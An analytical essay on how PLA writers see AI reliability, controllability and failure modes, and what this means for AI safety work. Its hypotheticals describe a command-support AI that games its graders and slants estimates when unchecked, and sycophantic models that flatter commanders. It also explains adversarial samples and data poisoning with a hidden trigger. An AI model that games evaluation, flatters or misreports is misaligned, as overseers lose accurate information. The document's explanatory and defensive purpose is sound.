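# The Chinese military's concern with controllable and reliable AI, and what it could mean for AI safety work

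## The Chinese military's use of AI and its words for safety

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It plans to build artificial intelligence (AI) into its weapons, logistics and, most ambitiously, command posts. Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to catch up with the United States. But writers in the PLA's newspapers and journals distrust the technology and describe it as opaque, easy to deceive and bad at handling situations outside its training.

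The PLA's hopes for AI have been accompanied by distrust of it for years. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. They concluded that the PLA regards AI as an opportunity to offset American technological superiority, but they also found Chinese writers warning that corrupted data could cripple AI systems and that nobody could properly interpret the systems' outputs. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, found that many PLA decision-makers were only starting to recognise how hard it will be to integrate AI, and that doing so might give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

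None of this has reduced the enthusiasm for AI. In November 2026, Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), compared preparing for AI-driven war to a quiz question that the PLA must answer, and answer before its opponent does. Zhang also complained that smart equipment that works alone, without shared data or trained people, is no more than high-tech ornaments.

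### The Party's army and its third modernization

The PLA answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) recounts that the CMC set up a Joint Operations Command Center by January 2016, along with new theatre commands that have similar centres. Much of the AI that PLA writers worry about would be used in such centres.

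Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization put troops into vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connected them through sensors and networks. It grew out of a command-automation pilot that Premier Zhou Enlai approved in 1973, and it sped up after Chinese officers studied the Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The third stage is intelligentization (智能化), the PLA's name for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Xi told the Party congress in October 2017 that the PLA should accelerate it. The stages overlap in practice, and Zhang complains that some units use intelligentized equipment with the habits of mechanized war.

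AI in a command post would help identify targets and plan strikes. Suppose a drone films a column of vehicles. Image-recognition software identifies one of them as a hostile missile launcher. A decision-support system, which analyses a situation and recommends courses of action, combines that finding with other reports and proposes which unit should strike, with what weapon and when. A commander approves or refuses. If the commander approves, the battery fires, the drone films the result, and the cycle starts again. The writers whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed expect AI to shorten the whole cycle, from collecting intelligence to making the decision. But if the software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, every later step is based on that mistake, and a faster cycle gives the commander less time to notice it.

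Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes PLA researchers working towards a "command brain" that they expect to be a long way off. Simulations are meant to train officers who have never fought a war and to generate data for the command brain to learn from. Nouwens lists the obstacles the researchers see, including bias, poor reliability, political risk and a shortage of trusted data.

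The PLA can rely on civilian developers for some of this. Under military-civil fusion (军民融合), China shares technology, people and suppliers between its civilian and military sectors, an approach it has long used in communications and space projects. Nouwens notes that the PLA benefits from a strong civilian AI industry, and suggests that civilian progress in decision-making software could roughly indicate what the military will be able to do. Staff officers may therefore end up using a model that a company trained for office work, along with any faults it already had.

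### Whose words count

The CMC publishes few of its decisions about AI, so outsiders rely mostly on writings by officers and military scholars, which vary widely in authority.

The statements that carry the most weight are formal ones, such as Xi's congress report, the national five-year plans, and the papers Chinese diplomats submit at the United Nations. They tend to be short and vague because they commit whoever issues them.

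*PLA Daily* (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper since 1956, comes next. Its editors check articles against military and Party positions, so a printed essay is at least an acceptable opinion. It is not an order, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that ideas in such outlets may not represent official policy. The paper also publishes essays with quite different attitudes toward military AI within weeks of each other. Zhang's call to race ahead appeared in late November 2026. On 1 October the paper had run *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms"), which opens by warning that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting ability. On 24 October it ran *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay on the timing and direction of military intelligentization that begins with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

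Scholars at the military academies write with more expertise and usually in their own names. The National Defense University trains the PLA's most senior commanders and sits directly under the CMC, while the National University of Defense Technology does much of the engineering research. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) combines the authority of its writers with that of *PLA Daily*, which gave it a full page. Both writers belong to the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The paper is therefore a serious document, but this does not make it policy.

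The technical journals come below these. The RAND team read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA affiliations, all published between January 2024 and July 2025. This group also includes defence-industry journals such as *Firepower and Command Control* (火力与指挥控制). Engineers write them for other engineers, and they can be franker about faults than a newspaper. Their accounts of problems still warrant some discount, because writers often go on to propose a solution and so have a reason to exaggerate the problem.

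### Four Chinese words and what they can mean

Chinese texts about AI risk lean on four words, often strung together as a formula. English translations hide how much each can cover.

安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually use "safety" for preventing harm that the system itself causes and "security" for protecting it from people who attack or steal it. A Chinese official who calls for AI 安全 may have in mind accidents, hackers, leaks or threats to political order.

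可靠 (*kekao*), the plainest of the four terms, means "reliable". 可信 (*kexin*) means "trustworthy" or "credible" and tends to serve as an umbrella term. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, includes transparency, explainability, fairness, predictability, reliability and human control under trustworthy AI. The centre's working group included staff of the National University of Defense Technology and retired PLA officers.

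可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", has two senses that are easy to confuse. The CISS glossary defines controllability as the ability of humans to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system. But the same characters appear in 自主可控, "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Both senses occur in *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, Jiangsu province's 2026 guide to major science projects. Its opening calls for an "independent and controllable" innovation system, which is about supply. A few lines later it asks developers for large models that are 安全可信、合规可控, roughly "safe and trustworthy, compliant and controllable", which is about how the models behave.

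Even official translators are inconsistent. China's 2022 working paper to the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons divides them into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The CISS glossary quotes one passage as requiring that acceptable weapons be "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used", and another as requiring systems that are "secure, reliable, manageable". Both phrases seem to translate largely the same Chinese words, but an English reader would find nothing about accidents in the second.

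### A system can be reliable and still be misaligned

Alignment (对齐) is a separate matter. It means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, including where nobody is checking. Alignment is not among the 26 numbered entries in the CISS glossary, although the glossary's definition of reliability refers to systems working towards their "intended goals". Rong and Hu use the word once, when they write that AI must be "aligned" to human values, and put it in quotation marks as they do with other borrowed terms.

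Engineers can write tests for reliability, robustness and controllability. For example, a decision-support system that ranks strike plans for a theatre command is reliable if it consistently ranks them correctly in the kind of situation its makers specified. It is robust if it still does so when conditions change or an enemy interferes, say by jamming half the sensors and feeding in false radar tracks. It is controllable if the duty officer can narrow its task, overrule it or switch it off.

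Now suppose its developers trained it on marks from staff officers, who gave higher marks to plans that supported the commander's first idea. The system has in effect learned to earn high marks. During trials, a second team checks every casualty estimate, so the system earns high marks by giving accurate ones. In a real crisis nobody has time to check, and the estimates drift towards what the commander hopes to see. This happens with or without jamming. The system would shut down at once if ordered to, but no officer gives the order because nothing looks wrong. The system is misaligned even though it has passed every test of reliability, robustness and controllability.

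A system with slanted estimates is unreliable measured against what the officers wanted. In a contract or a test report, though, reliability means doing a specified job under stated conditions, and the system did that in the testers' conditions. The specification itself can also be the problem. A supply program that must minimise delivery times to the front may do so perfectly, in any weather and under cyberattack, by draining the fuel reserve that the field hospitals depend on. The program meets its specification and an officer can stop it whenever he likes, but it does not do what its commanders meant.

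A model can also pursue its users' intentions faithfully and still be too clumsy for the work. A military that wants dependable AI therefore has good reason to pay for the first three properties, but it might not notice that its systems lack the fourth. How much that matters depends on how capable the systems become. If a program that ranks plans gives slanted estimates, the hazard is confined to one command post. The same fault in an AI that matched people across most intellectual work would be harder to find and could do far more damage.

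### Is there a Chinese state AGI programme?

AI of that kind is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that the Chinese state is running a dedicated programme to build it, with or without the PLA. Specialists disagree about how close the government has come to making AGI a goal.

Most analysts think China has not made AGI a goal. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) said flatly that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI. The national "AI+" plan of August 2025 is consistent with that view, since its headline targets are 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials preoccupied with spreading AI through the economy in forms that they can monitor and steer. Matthew Johnson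 disagrees in Jamestown's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that Beijing and several provinces have been writing AGI into local initiatives since 2020, that the AI+ plan carried it into national targets, and that the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as parts of one strategy.

Much of this disagreement is over how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a model that can do many tasks. The English translator of Rong and Hu's article argues that most of Johnson's evidence fits the second meaning better. The Jiangsu guide supports this reading, because it sets "key technologies" of 通用人工智能 as a goal for the province in the same sentence as better chips and smarter factories.

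The national five-year plan of March 2026 did not settle the matter. Its one line on 通用人工智能, reproduced in Chinese in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, calls for exploring "development paths" for it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But the mention is only half a sentence in a plan of some 140 pages, which is weak evidence of a crash programme however the term is translated.

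The funding made public so far points the same way. China has a national science and technology "major project" for AI. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (the guide to the first round of public projects for 2026) sets the overall aim of bringing Chinese AI to a world-leading level and widening its use in the economy, society and national defence. The first task it lists is AI agents that help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. Hu Mengwei (2026), in *首个新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项启动*, reported for *Tianjin Daily* on the launch of what the headline calls the first project. A team at Tianjin University leads it and will build a materials-science agent. Its funding totals 100 million yuan (about $14 million), including 20 million from central funds, which is a respectable research grant but a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. On 27 November 2026 the major project's managers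 invited applications for 2027, in a notice carried by the news site ScienceNet (科学网, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项项目申报指南发布*, 2026). The notice mentions neither AGI nor the military, but it covers only "public" (公开) projects, so it doesn't show whether there are others.

Chinese companies speak much more openly about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the firm's destination, and the head of Zhipu has said something similar. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which makes the companies' ambition hard to separate fully from the state's. It also found that Chinese labs define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work". Their main handicap is computing power. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen team estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times as much.

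There is even less evidence about the PLA's part. The major project's aims list national defence as one of several fields of application. Rong and Hu considered at length how AGI would affect war, but their translator found no visible follow-up, and PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the deployment of DeepSeek's models. This lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that China has an AGI programme with military involvement, because a very large training effort needs chips, electricity and well-known researchers, which are hard to hide completely. But the reason is not a strong one. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little sign of a top-down Chinese AGI effort in 2025, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector, and Nouwens judges that outsiders cannot accurately measure even how far the PLA has integrated the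 AI it already has. Such a programme is therefore a hypothesis, though not a far-fetched one. The state might, for instance, take closer control of a leading company and give the PLA a say in what it builds.

### Two ways it could go

If that happened, officers would come to the programme already complaining about systems that nobody can interpret and that fail outside the laboratory. Those complaints might give alignment specialists access to the models, a budget, and the power to delay or block a deployment. A commander who fears that a system will perform well in trials but differently in war is worried about a problem that alignment researchers study, even if he has never heard the word 对齐 (alignment), and he has the rank to insist on an answer.

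The same complaints could just as easily narrow AI safety work. The PLA might ask for AI that meets its specification, withstands jamming and stops on command, and treat the problem as solved once a system passed those tests. Specialists would have plenty of equipment to test, perhaps for good pay, but nobody would have the job of finding out whether an AI as capable as its operators was trying to do what they intended.

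## Technical failures that Chinese defence researchers worry about

Chinese journals record in some detail the complaints that officers would bring to such a programme. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collects them. It covers 130 articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss barriers to building or fielding it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 list no affiliation.

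Bresnick found the articles by searching a Chinese academic database for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". These search terms favour articles about weapons over articles about logistics. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated an author's recommendation as a sign of weakness in the PLA, which is a sensible way to read writers who have to be careful.

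Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA. Many of them work outside it, and insiders may not know about its newest systems or be free to discuss them. Self-censorship and state censorship may also have removed the bluntest criticism. Some of the worries are second-hand. Five of the 20 entries in the study's table of concerns about trustworthiness cite the same 2020 article, by Zeng Zilin, about the American military's adoption of AI. None of the 20 describes an accident with a Chinese system.

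The articles reflect what Chinese specialists believed before large language models such as ChatGPT changed the field, and some of those beliefs are now out of date. Several authors judged that AI could not reason by itself or handle abstract concepts, which is no longer true of the leading models. Two researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2021 that, compared with other powers, "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy". In July 2026, Zhang Shuangxi of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences told *PLA Daily*, in the interview *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* ("Taking a Chinese path to AI innovation"), that China was level with the rest of the world in AI and ahead in some fields. Zhang was speaking of AI in general, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but his tone is more confident.

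Concern about faults has continued even though the earlier modesty has faded. In a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article, *以工程化思维推进算法转化应用* ("Using an engineering mindset to put algorithms to use"), Zeng Zilin and Zheng Zhengbing wrote that algorithms with excellent laboratory scores adapt poorly, lose stability and cope badly with jamming on a real training ground. (This may or may not be the Zeng Zilin of 2020.) They want military algorithms to be highly reliable, explainable, hard to deceive, hard to jam and completely free of error, which is close to the headings in the CSET table.

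### Explainability and controllability

Nobody can tell why a neural network gave a particular answer just by inspecting it. A network that classifies images takes in each image as a set of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as "launcher" or "truck". During training, a program compares the network's scores with the right answers for thousands of examples and adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, and no single weight stands for one.

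An officer who sees "missile launcher, 94 percent" on a screen therefore cannot tell whether the network responded to the launch rails or to the muddy clearing where launchers stood in most of the training photographs. If he has time, he can check the finding against other reports. Otherwise, he has to trust the score or ignore it. The researchers Bresnick read expected distrustful soldiers to use such systems poorly or not at all. Explainability has eight of the table's 20 entries, more than any other heading.

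Zeng and Zheng ask for algorithms whose reasoning people can trace and check. Large language models can write out reasons for their answers in plain Chinese, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answers. A staff officer could therefore read a persuasive justification and still not know how the model reached its answer.

Whether people can control an AI system depends less on its neural network than on what surrounds it. A network turns any input into an output, and people can stop it only if they have a working link, an off switch and enough time to use them. A drone that loses its link keeps doing whatever its training prepared it to do. Training can make this worse if developers reward the drone's software only for finishing missions, because nothing then adjusts the weights towards obeying a recall order.

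The table has only two entries on controllability, and both are based on legal articles, about crimes involving AI weapons and how the rules of war apply to them. A more practical version of the problem appears in what the researchers Bresnick reviewed wrote about communications. They considered long-range underwater data links difficult or even impossible to establish, and some wanted to make up for poor links in general by giving unmanned vehicles more autonomy. An underwater drone could then keep working while out of contact, but nobody could call it back.

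Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found fears of losing control in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 touched on intelligentization. One author insisted on preventing flaws in design and manufacture, and warned against completely removing weapons from human control. The defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said something similar in March 2026, in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI must stay under human direction and not run out of control"), but Jiang was criticising the United States, so the remark is better evidence of Chinese diplomacy than of what PLA engineers fear.

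### Reliability and robustness

Neural networks are hard to make reliable because training reduces the average error, and a good average can hide a rare failure. If one training image in a thousand shows a launcher under camouflage netting, a network that misses all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. It might score 99.9 percent in testing and still fail every time a crew met a netted launcher. Training of this kind cannot guarantee the complete absence of error that Zeng and Zheng demand.

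Language models can also fail without users noticing. According to Takagi, writers in *PLA Daily* noted in 2023 that ChatGPT predicts the next word from probabilities in its training data, and concluded that it could give only random answers on military subjects outside that data. The danger is greater than "random" suggests, because the answers are usually fluent and plausible, which makes false ones hard to spot. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers in 2024 and 2025 were looking for ways to reduce these "hallucinations". Some scholars also worried that AI makes mistakes so unlike human ones that users would not think to look for them.

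Even without enemy interference, a model can fail when the conditions it is used in differ from its training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Training does little to constrain what a network does with inputs unlike its training examples, and the network will still produce a score for them, often a confident one. For example, a sonar classifier that works well in the shallow Yellow Sea may misidentify a submarine in the deep basins of the South China Sea, where sound travels differently.

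The Chinese researchers Bresnick cites also warn about adversarial samples, which are inputs that an enemy has altered to make a model err. The alterations can be tiny because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This moves the score by ε × n × m, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength moves it by only about ε × √n × m if the weights are of similar size, because most of the changes cancel out. With 10,000 pixels, an ε of 0.02 and weights of about 0.01, the attack moves the score by 2 and the noise moves it by 0.02. A classifier that handles random noise well can therefore fail on an altered image that looks no worse to a human.

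Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in much the same way. An attacker in the field has a harder job, because the pattern has to be put on a physical object, such as a hull or a warehouse roof, and work from several angles and in the rain. But the attacker doesn't always need a copy of the network, since a pattern that fools one model often fools another with similar training.

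An enemy can also attack earlier, through the training data. Suppose an enemy agent adds a few hundred pictures of destroyers that carry a particular painted mark, and labels them "merchant ship". The network may learn that the mark means a merchant ship. Ordinary tests will not reveal this, because their pictures do not have the mark. The articles in the CSET study warn that adversaries could contaminate data, and that the more data a military has, the harder it is to protect. Wang and colleagues found that later PLA authors worried about backdoors of this general kind, and about fake signals, maps and videos made to deceive AI. Scholars at the PLA's army research institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable its various AI systems are.

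Some PLA writers think neural networks can make fragile equipment more reliable. In *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”* ("AI sharpens the far-seeing eye"), a *PLA Daily* article of November 2026, Wu Zhijian recommended deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) for radars that miss small targets, are easily jammed and misidentify what they find. Wu describes radars that keep learning in combat, training on incoming echoes and jamming and adjusting their own settings. This could help, since older radars rely on preset parameters and cope poorly when the jamming keeps changing. But the enemy partly chooses the signals a radar receives in battle, so it could poison the radar's training data without breaking into a computer.

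### Predictability and bias

A system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do in a situation they have not tried. Two networks can get the same score on every test and still behave differently in combat. Training usually starts from random weights, and a large network has an enormous number of settings that fit the training data about equally well. These settings give similar answers to familiar inputs but may give different answers to unfamiliar ones. A unit that has exercised for a year with one version of a drone swarm may find that, after an update, the swarm passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right, which takes it into the path of friendly artillery.

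Four entries in the CSET table concern predictability. The researchers cited there blame the black-box character of machine learning and expect accidents and mistakes. Others feared that such mistakes could escalate a crisis. A *PLA Daily* essay of 5 November 2026, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), argues that AI has improved what commanders can see but has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. A digital map with crisp symbols looks more certain than contradictory reports, even if a network drew the map from those same reports.

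The only entry on bias concerns image recognition. The worry is more about misjudgements and false alarms than about fairness between social groups. A network uses whatever features separate the labels in its training data. If most pictures of American destroyers came from press photographers on sunny days, and most pictures of Chinese destroyers came from the PLA's own drones, the network could score well by telling the cameras apart. It would then probably label an American destroyer filmed by a PLA drone as Chinese. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers who recognised that such bias might be accidental or introduced by an enemy.

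### Why the PLA has too little of the right data

Most of these failures get worse when data are scarce, and PLA writers think the PLA's shortage is severe. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the writers Bresnick studied worried that this left the PLA without combat data to train on. Its exercises provided some data, but they lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them might behave differently in war. Simulations were slow and expensive. Some writers doubted that any amount of data could give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

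Some of the problems come from poor record-keeping. In an article on naval gunnery, experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data are kept on paper and seldom digitised. This introduces inaccuracies and prevents other parts of the military from training their own systems on the data. Other authors complained that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so neither its own organisations nor its suppliers can find them.

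A war would produce data, but somebody would still have to label them. Training of this kind needs the right answer for every example, and in battle the right answer is often unknown. If a crew fires at a radar contact and it disappears, the contact may have been a frigate that sank, a decoy, or an echo off the waves. Takagi found writers in *PLA Daily* complaining that reconnaissance data and intercepted communications arrive in bulk without labels, and that enemy deception mixes false data with true. Wang and colleagues found the same shortage reported in later journals, with particular gaps in data for complex air combat and for underwater settings, where sensors are limited.

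The PLA's disadvantage is probably smaller than its writers suggest. American forces have fought many times since 1979, but never against a navy or air force comparable to China's, so they also lack data on the kind of war the PLA is preparing for. Bresnick notes that the American military seems to face similar problems in managing its data and building AI it can trust.

### Twenty hostile ships among ten thousand

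One difficulty in the CSET study is telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters. A hypothetical example shows why this is so hard. A classifier processes 10,000 vessel tracks, of which 20 are hostile. If it detects 95 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, it flags 19 hostile tracks and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of its alarms, 19 ÷ (19 + 200), are correct.

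The classifier still classifies about 98 percent of all tracks correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.8 percent correctly. The detection rate may be doubtful too. If the testers had only 20 hostile tracks and the classifier caught 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent. They would need many more hostile examples to narrow that range, and a navy that has not fought for decades doesn't have them.

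When a crisis begins, fishing crews switch off their transponders, merchant captains take unusual routes to avoid trouble, and hostile ships copy the speed and course of freighters. Little of this resembles the training data. Suppose the disguise cuts the detection rate to 70 percent, and the changes in civilian traffic triple the false-alarm rate to 6 percent.

| Conditions | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Alarms that are right |
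|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trials | 19 of 20 | about 200 | 9% |
| Hostile ships disguise themselves | 14 of 20 | about 200 | 7% |
| Civilian traffic changes | 19 of 20 | about 599 | 3% |
| Both | 14 of 20 | about 599 | 2% |

Fishing boats and freighters reduce the quality of the alarms more than the enemy does, because there are so many more of them. If an officer needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 18 hours under the trial conditions and about 51 hours in the crisis. Staff under that pressure may start ignoring alarms, or may accept them without checking, an error known as automation bias.

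The number of hostile ships can also rise, which can make a failing classifier seem improved to a commander who judges it by the share of its alarms that are correct. If 200 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile and the classifier performs at its crisis rates, about 19 percent of its alarms are correct, twice the share in the trials, but it misses 60 of the hostile ships.

### Proposed remedies

To make up for missing data, some of the researchers Bresnick cites wanted to simulate data from several kinds of sensor at once or to expand small datasets artificially. Wang and colleagues found PLA researchers still recommending synthetic data in 2025. A simulator could generate 5,000 hostile tracks to add to the 20 real ones, but the network would then learn how the simulator's programmers think a hostile captain behaves. If real captains behave differently, the extra data may raise test scores without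 improving performance at sea, especially if the test tracks come from the same simulator.

Small-sample learning methods are meant to get more out of the real examples. In transfer learning, developers first train a network on a similar task with plenty of data, such as sorting civilian ships by type, and then adjust it with the few military examples they have. By then the network can already distinguish ordinary speeds, turns and routes, so it only has to learn from the 20 hostile tracks what hostile ships do differently. Bayesian program learning represents each example as a small procedure made of reusable parts, and may need only one or a few examples to recognise a new type. Articles in the PLA-linked journals of 2024 and 2025 also discuss models with fewer parameters, which have less room to memorise the chance details of a small sample.

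Other authors wanted to add human knowledge directly, as knowledge graphs, which are collections of linked facts that a machine can use. A graph that recorded which radar each class of ship carries could expose a supposed freighter with a destroyer's radar. All of these methods make better use of what the PLA already knows, so they help much less against a deception that appears in neither the sample nor the graph.

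Zeng and Zheng recommend training on adversarial samples from the battlefield. In the usual procedure, developers attack their own network, add the altered inputs to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat. This tends to protect the network against attacks the developers thought of, so the enemy has to find others. Zeng and Zheng also want large models in the rear to analyse the overall situation and light ones at the front, where computing power is limited and answers are needed quickly. Engineers would shrink the front-line models by training them to imitate larger ones, storing their weights less precisely and cutting out parts of the network. Such compression can reduce accuracy on rare inputs, which in the ship example are the hostile ships, even when average accuracy barely changes.

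In human-machine teaming, the software is expected to make mistakes, and a person checks its alarms. Even though only 9 percent of its alarms are right, the classifier cuts the number of tracks the officer must check from 10,000 to about 220 and misses only one hostile ship. This is a real help to a navy that has time to check. In the crisis, the officer has more than 600 tracks to check, and the classifier has missed six hostile ships.

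The most ambitious proposal would do without combat data. Takagi describes a *PLA Daily* argument that AI could learn to predict future wars without human experience of war, much as the program AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself. A similarly optimistic author compared the problems of conventional warfare to the horse manure on London's streets, which stopped mattering once cars replaced carriages. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go, so its practice games were real games. Nobody knows the exact rules of a naval war, so an AI trained on millions of simulated ones would mainly learn how to win in the simulator.

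## AI advice in command decisions

In a command post, one program's output becomes the next program's input, and the commander may see only the final result. PLA writers have raised concerns about every step in this process. Early versions of the software already exist. According to Defense One (2025), a lab at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the CMC, developed Aiwu LLM+, which adds a language model and a virtual assistant to command information systems to help plan tasks. Kania describes War Skull (战颅), a decision-support program from the National University of Defense Technology that competed in wargames and has reportedly moved towards operational use.

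### From data to order

Suppose a theatre commander wants to reinforce an island garrison and asks the staff for a plan. Their AI software draws on readiness reports from three brigades, weather, ship positions and intercepted signals. The brigades report that 270 of their 300 vehicles work, when only 210 do, and every later calculation uses 270. Training data can also cause errors. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), a study of *PLA Daily*, found articles warning that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. An enemy can also corrupt the data deliberately. Chang Chih-wei (張志威) recommends contaminating the PLA's data and luring its AI into mistakes in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article on Chinese wargaming for Taiwan's navy journal.

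The software then merges the data into a picture of the situation, usually a map. In *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"), a June 2026 essay in *PLA Daily*, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao argue that floods of information, fast-changing events and enemy action can create new kinds of fog instead of clearing the old one. PLA units practise creating that fog in exercises. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which the Blue Force, which plays the enemy, seemed to destroy the Red Force's artillery in waves but had actually fallen into a trap.

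The software can add errors of its own. Chang says War Skull and a similar system, 先知 ("Prophet"), fill in what sensors have missed. If the map uses the same symbol for an inferred patrol boat as for one tracked by radar, the commander will think both have been detected.

Next, the software drafts options. Kania found growing PLA interest in using language models for this, and in dividing command work among several AI agents. The appeal is speed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system outside China that generates several courses of action and reduces some of the staff's mental load. PLA writers fear that such options will be unoriginal. In the island example, the program might suggest sailing tonight, flying tomorrow or waiting for better weather. If no plan in its training data used an empty convoy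 as bait, it may never offer the commander that option.

The program needs a score to rank the options. A simple one is p − k × l, where p is the chance of success, l is the share of the force lost and k is the weight given to losses. Suppose sailing tonight has a 70 percent chance of success and loses 30 percent of the force, while flying tomorrow has a 65 percent chance and loses 10 percent. With k at 0.1, sailing scores 0.67 and flying 0.64. With k at 0.5, sailing scores 0.55 and flying 0.60. Flying ranks first whenever k is above 0.25. Someone has to choose k, and a commander who sees only the ranking may not know that this choice was made. A sycophantic model, meaning one that gives users the answers they want, could also skew p and l so that the commander's preferred option ranked first.

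The commander then chooses, often without time to ask how the program reached its ranking, and the software turns the choice into orders. Zhu and Cai worry that commanders with a very detailed picture will get lost in local matters and stifle their subordinates' initiative. *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* ("Getting fighting power from flexible command"), a *PLA Daily* essay of October 2026, proposes more agile procedures and "dynamic" delegation of authority, though always under centralized, unified command. Delegation would help in the island example, where the officers at the port can see that 90 of the vehicles will not start but need permission to change the plan.

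### Four warnings in *PLA Daily*

*PLA Daily* has published at least four articles since the end of 2024 about how AI affects military command. The earlier articles focus on what machines lack, while the later ones focus more on how officers interact with the machines they use.

The article of 31 December 2024 makes a general case against replacing commanders with AI. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reports its argument that AI lacks self-awareness, stays within boundaries its algorithms set in advance, and can neither reflect on its actions nor take responsibility for them, while a human commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weakness. The article proposes a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions, partly to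 guard against errors from AI's black-box nature.

That division is less clear than the slogan suggests, because a machine that has analysed the data and suggested the actions has already shaped the plan that the human is supposed to make. In the island example, the commander would keep full authority over the final decision, but all three options would depend on 60 vehicles that do not work.

The article of 9 June 2026 discusses sycophancy, one form of this problem. As Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article attributed sycophancy to training methods and human feedback, and called it a "severe threat" to a military that relies increasingly on automated systems. It said a sycophantic model could keep its users in "information cocoons" and confirm decisions they had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives.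 The article predicted more miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as generative AI spread through command, intelligence and wargaming, and called for preventive action.

This article is the closest of the four to alignment because it describes a fault in the goal the model learned in training. More computing power or a better radar would not fix that fault.

The essay of 5 November 2026 on uncertainty in command argues that AI hides doubt in every link of the chain. As an illustration, if the data, the picture, the options and the ranking are each sound 90 percent of the time, and their faults are independent, all four are sound only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). A screen showing only the last step's confidence would read 90 percent. One remedy is to carry the doubts forward, so that the ranking shows which vehicles nobody has inspected and which boats the software inferred.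 In June, Zhu and Cai had proposed a more traditional remedy, in which commanders treat precision as relative and practise deciding on incomplete information, because an officer who waits for a perfect picture will miss his chance.

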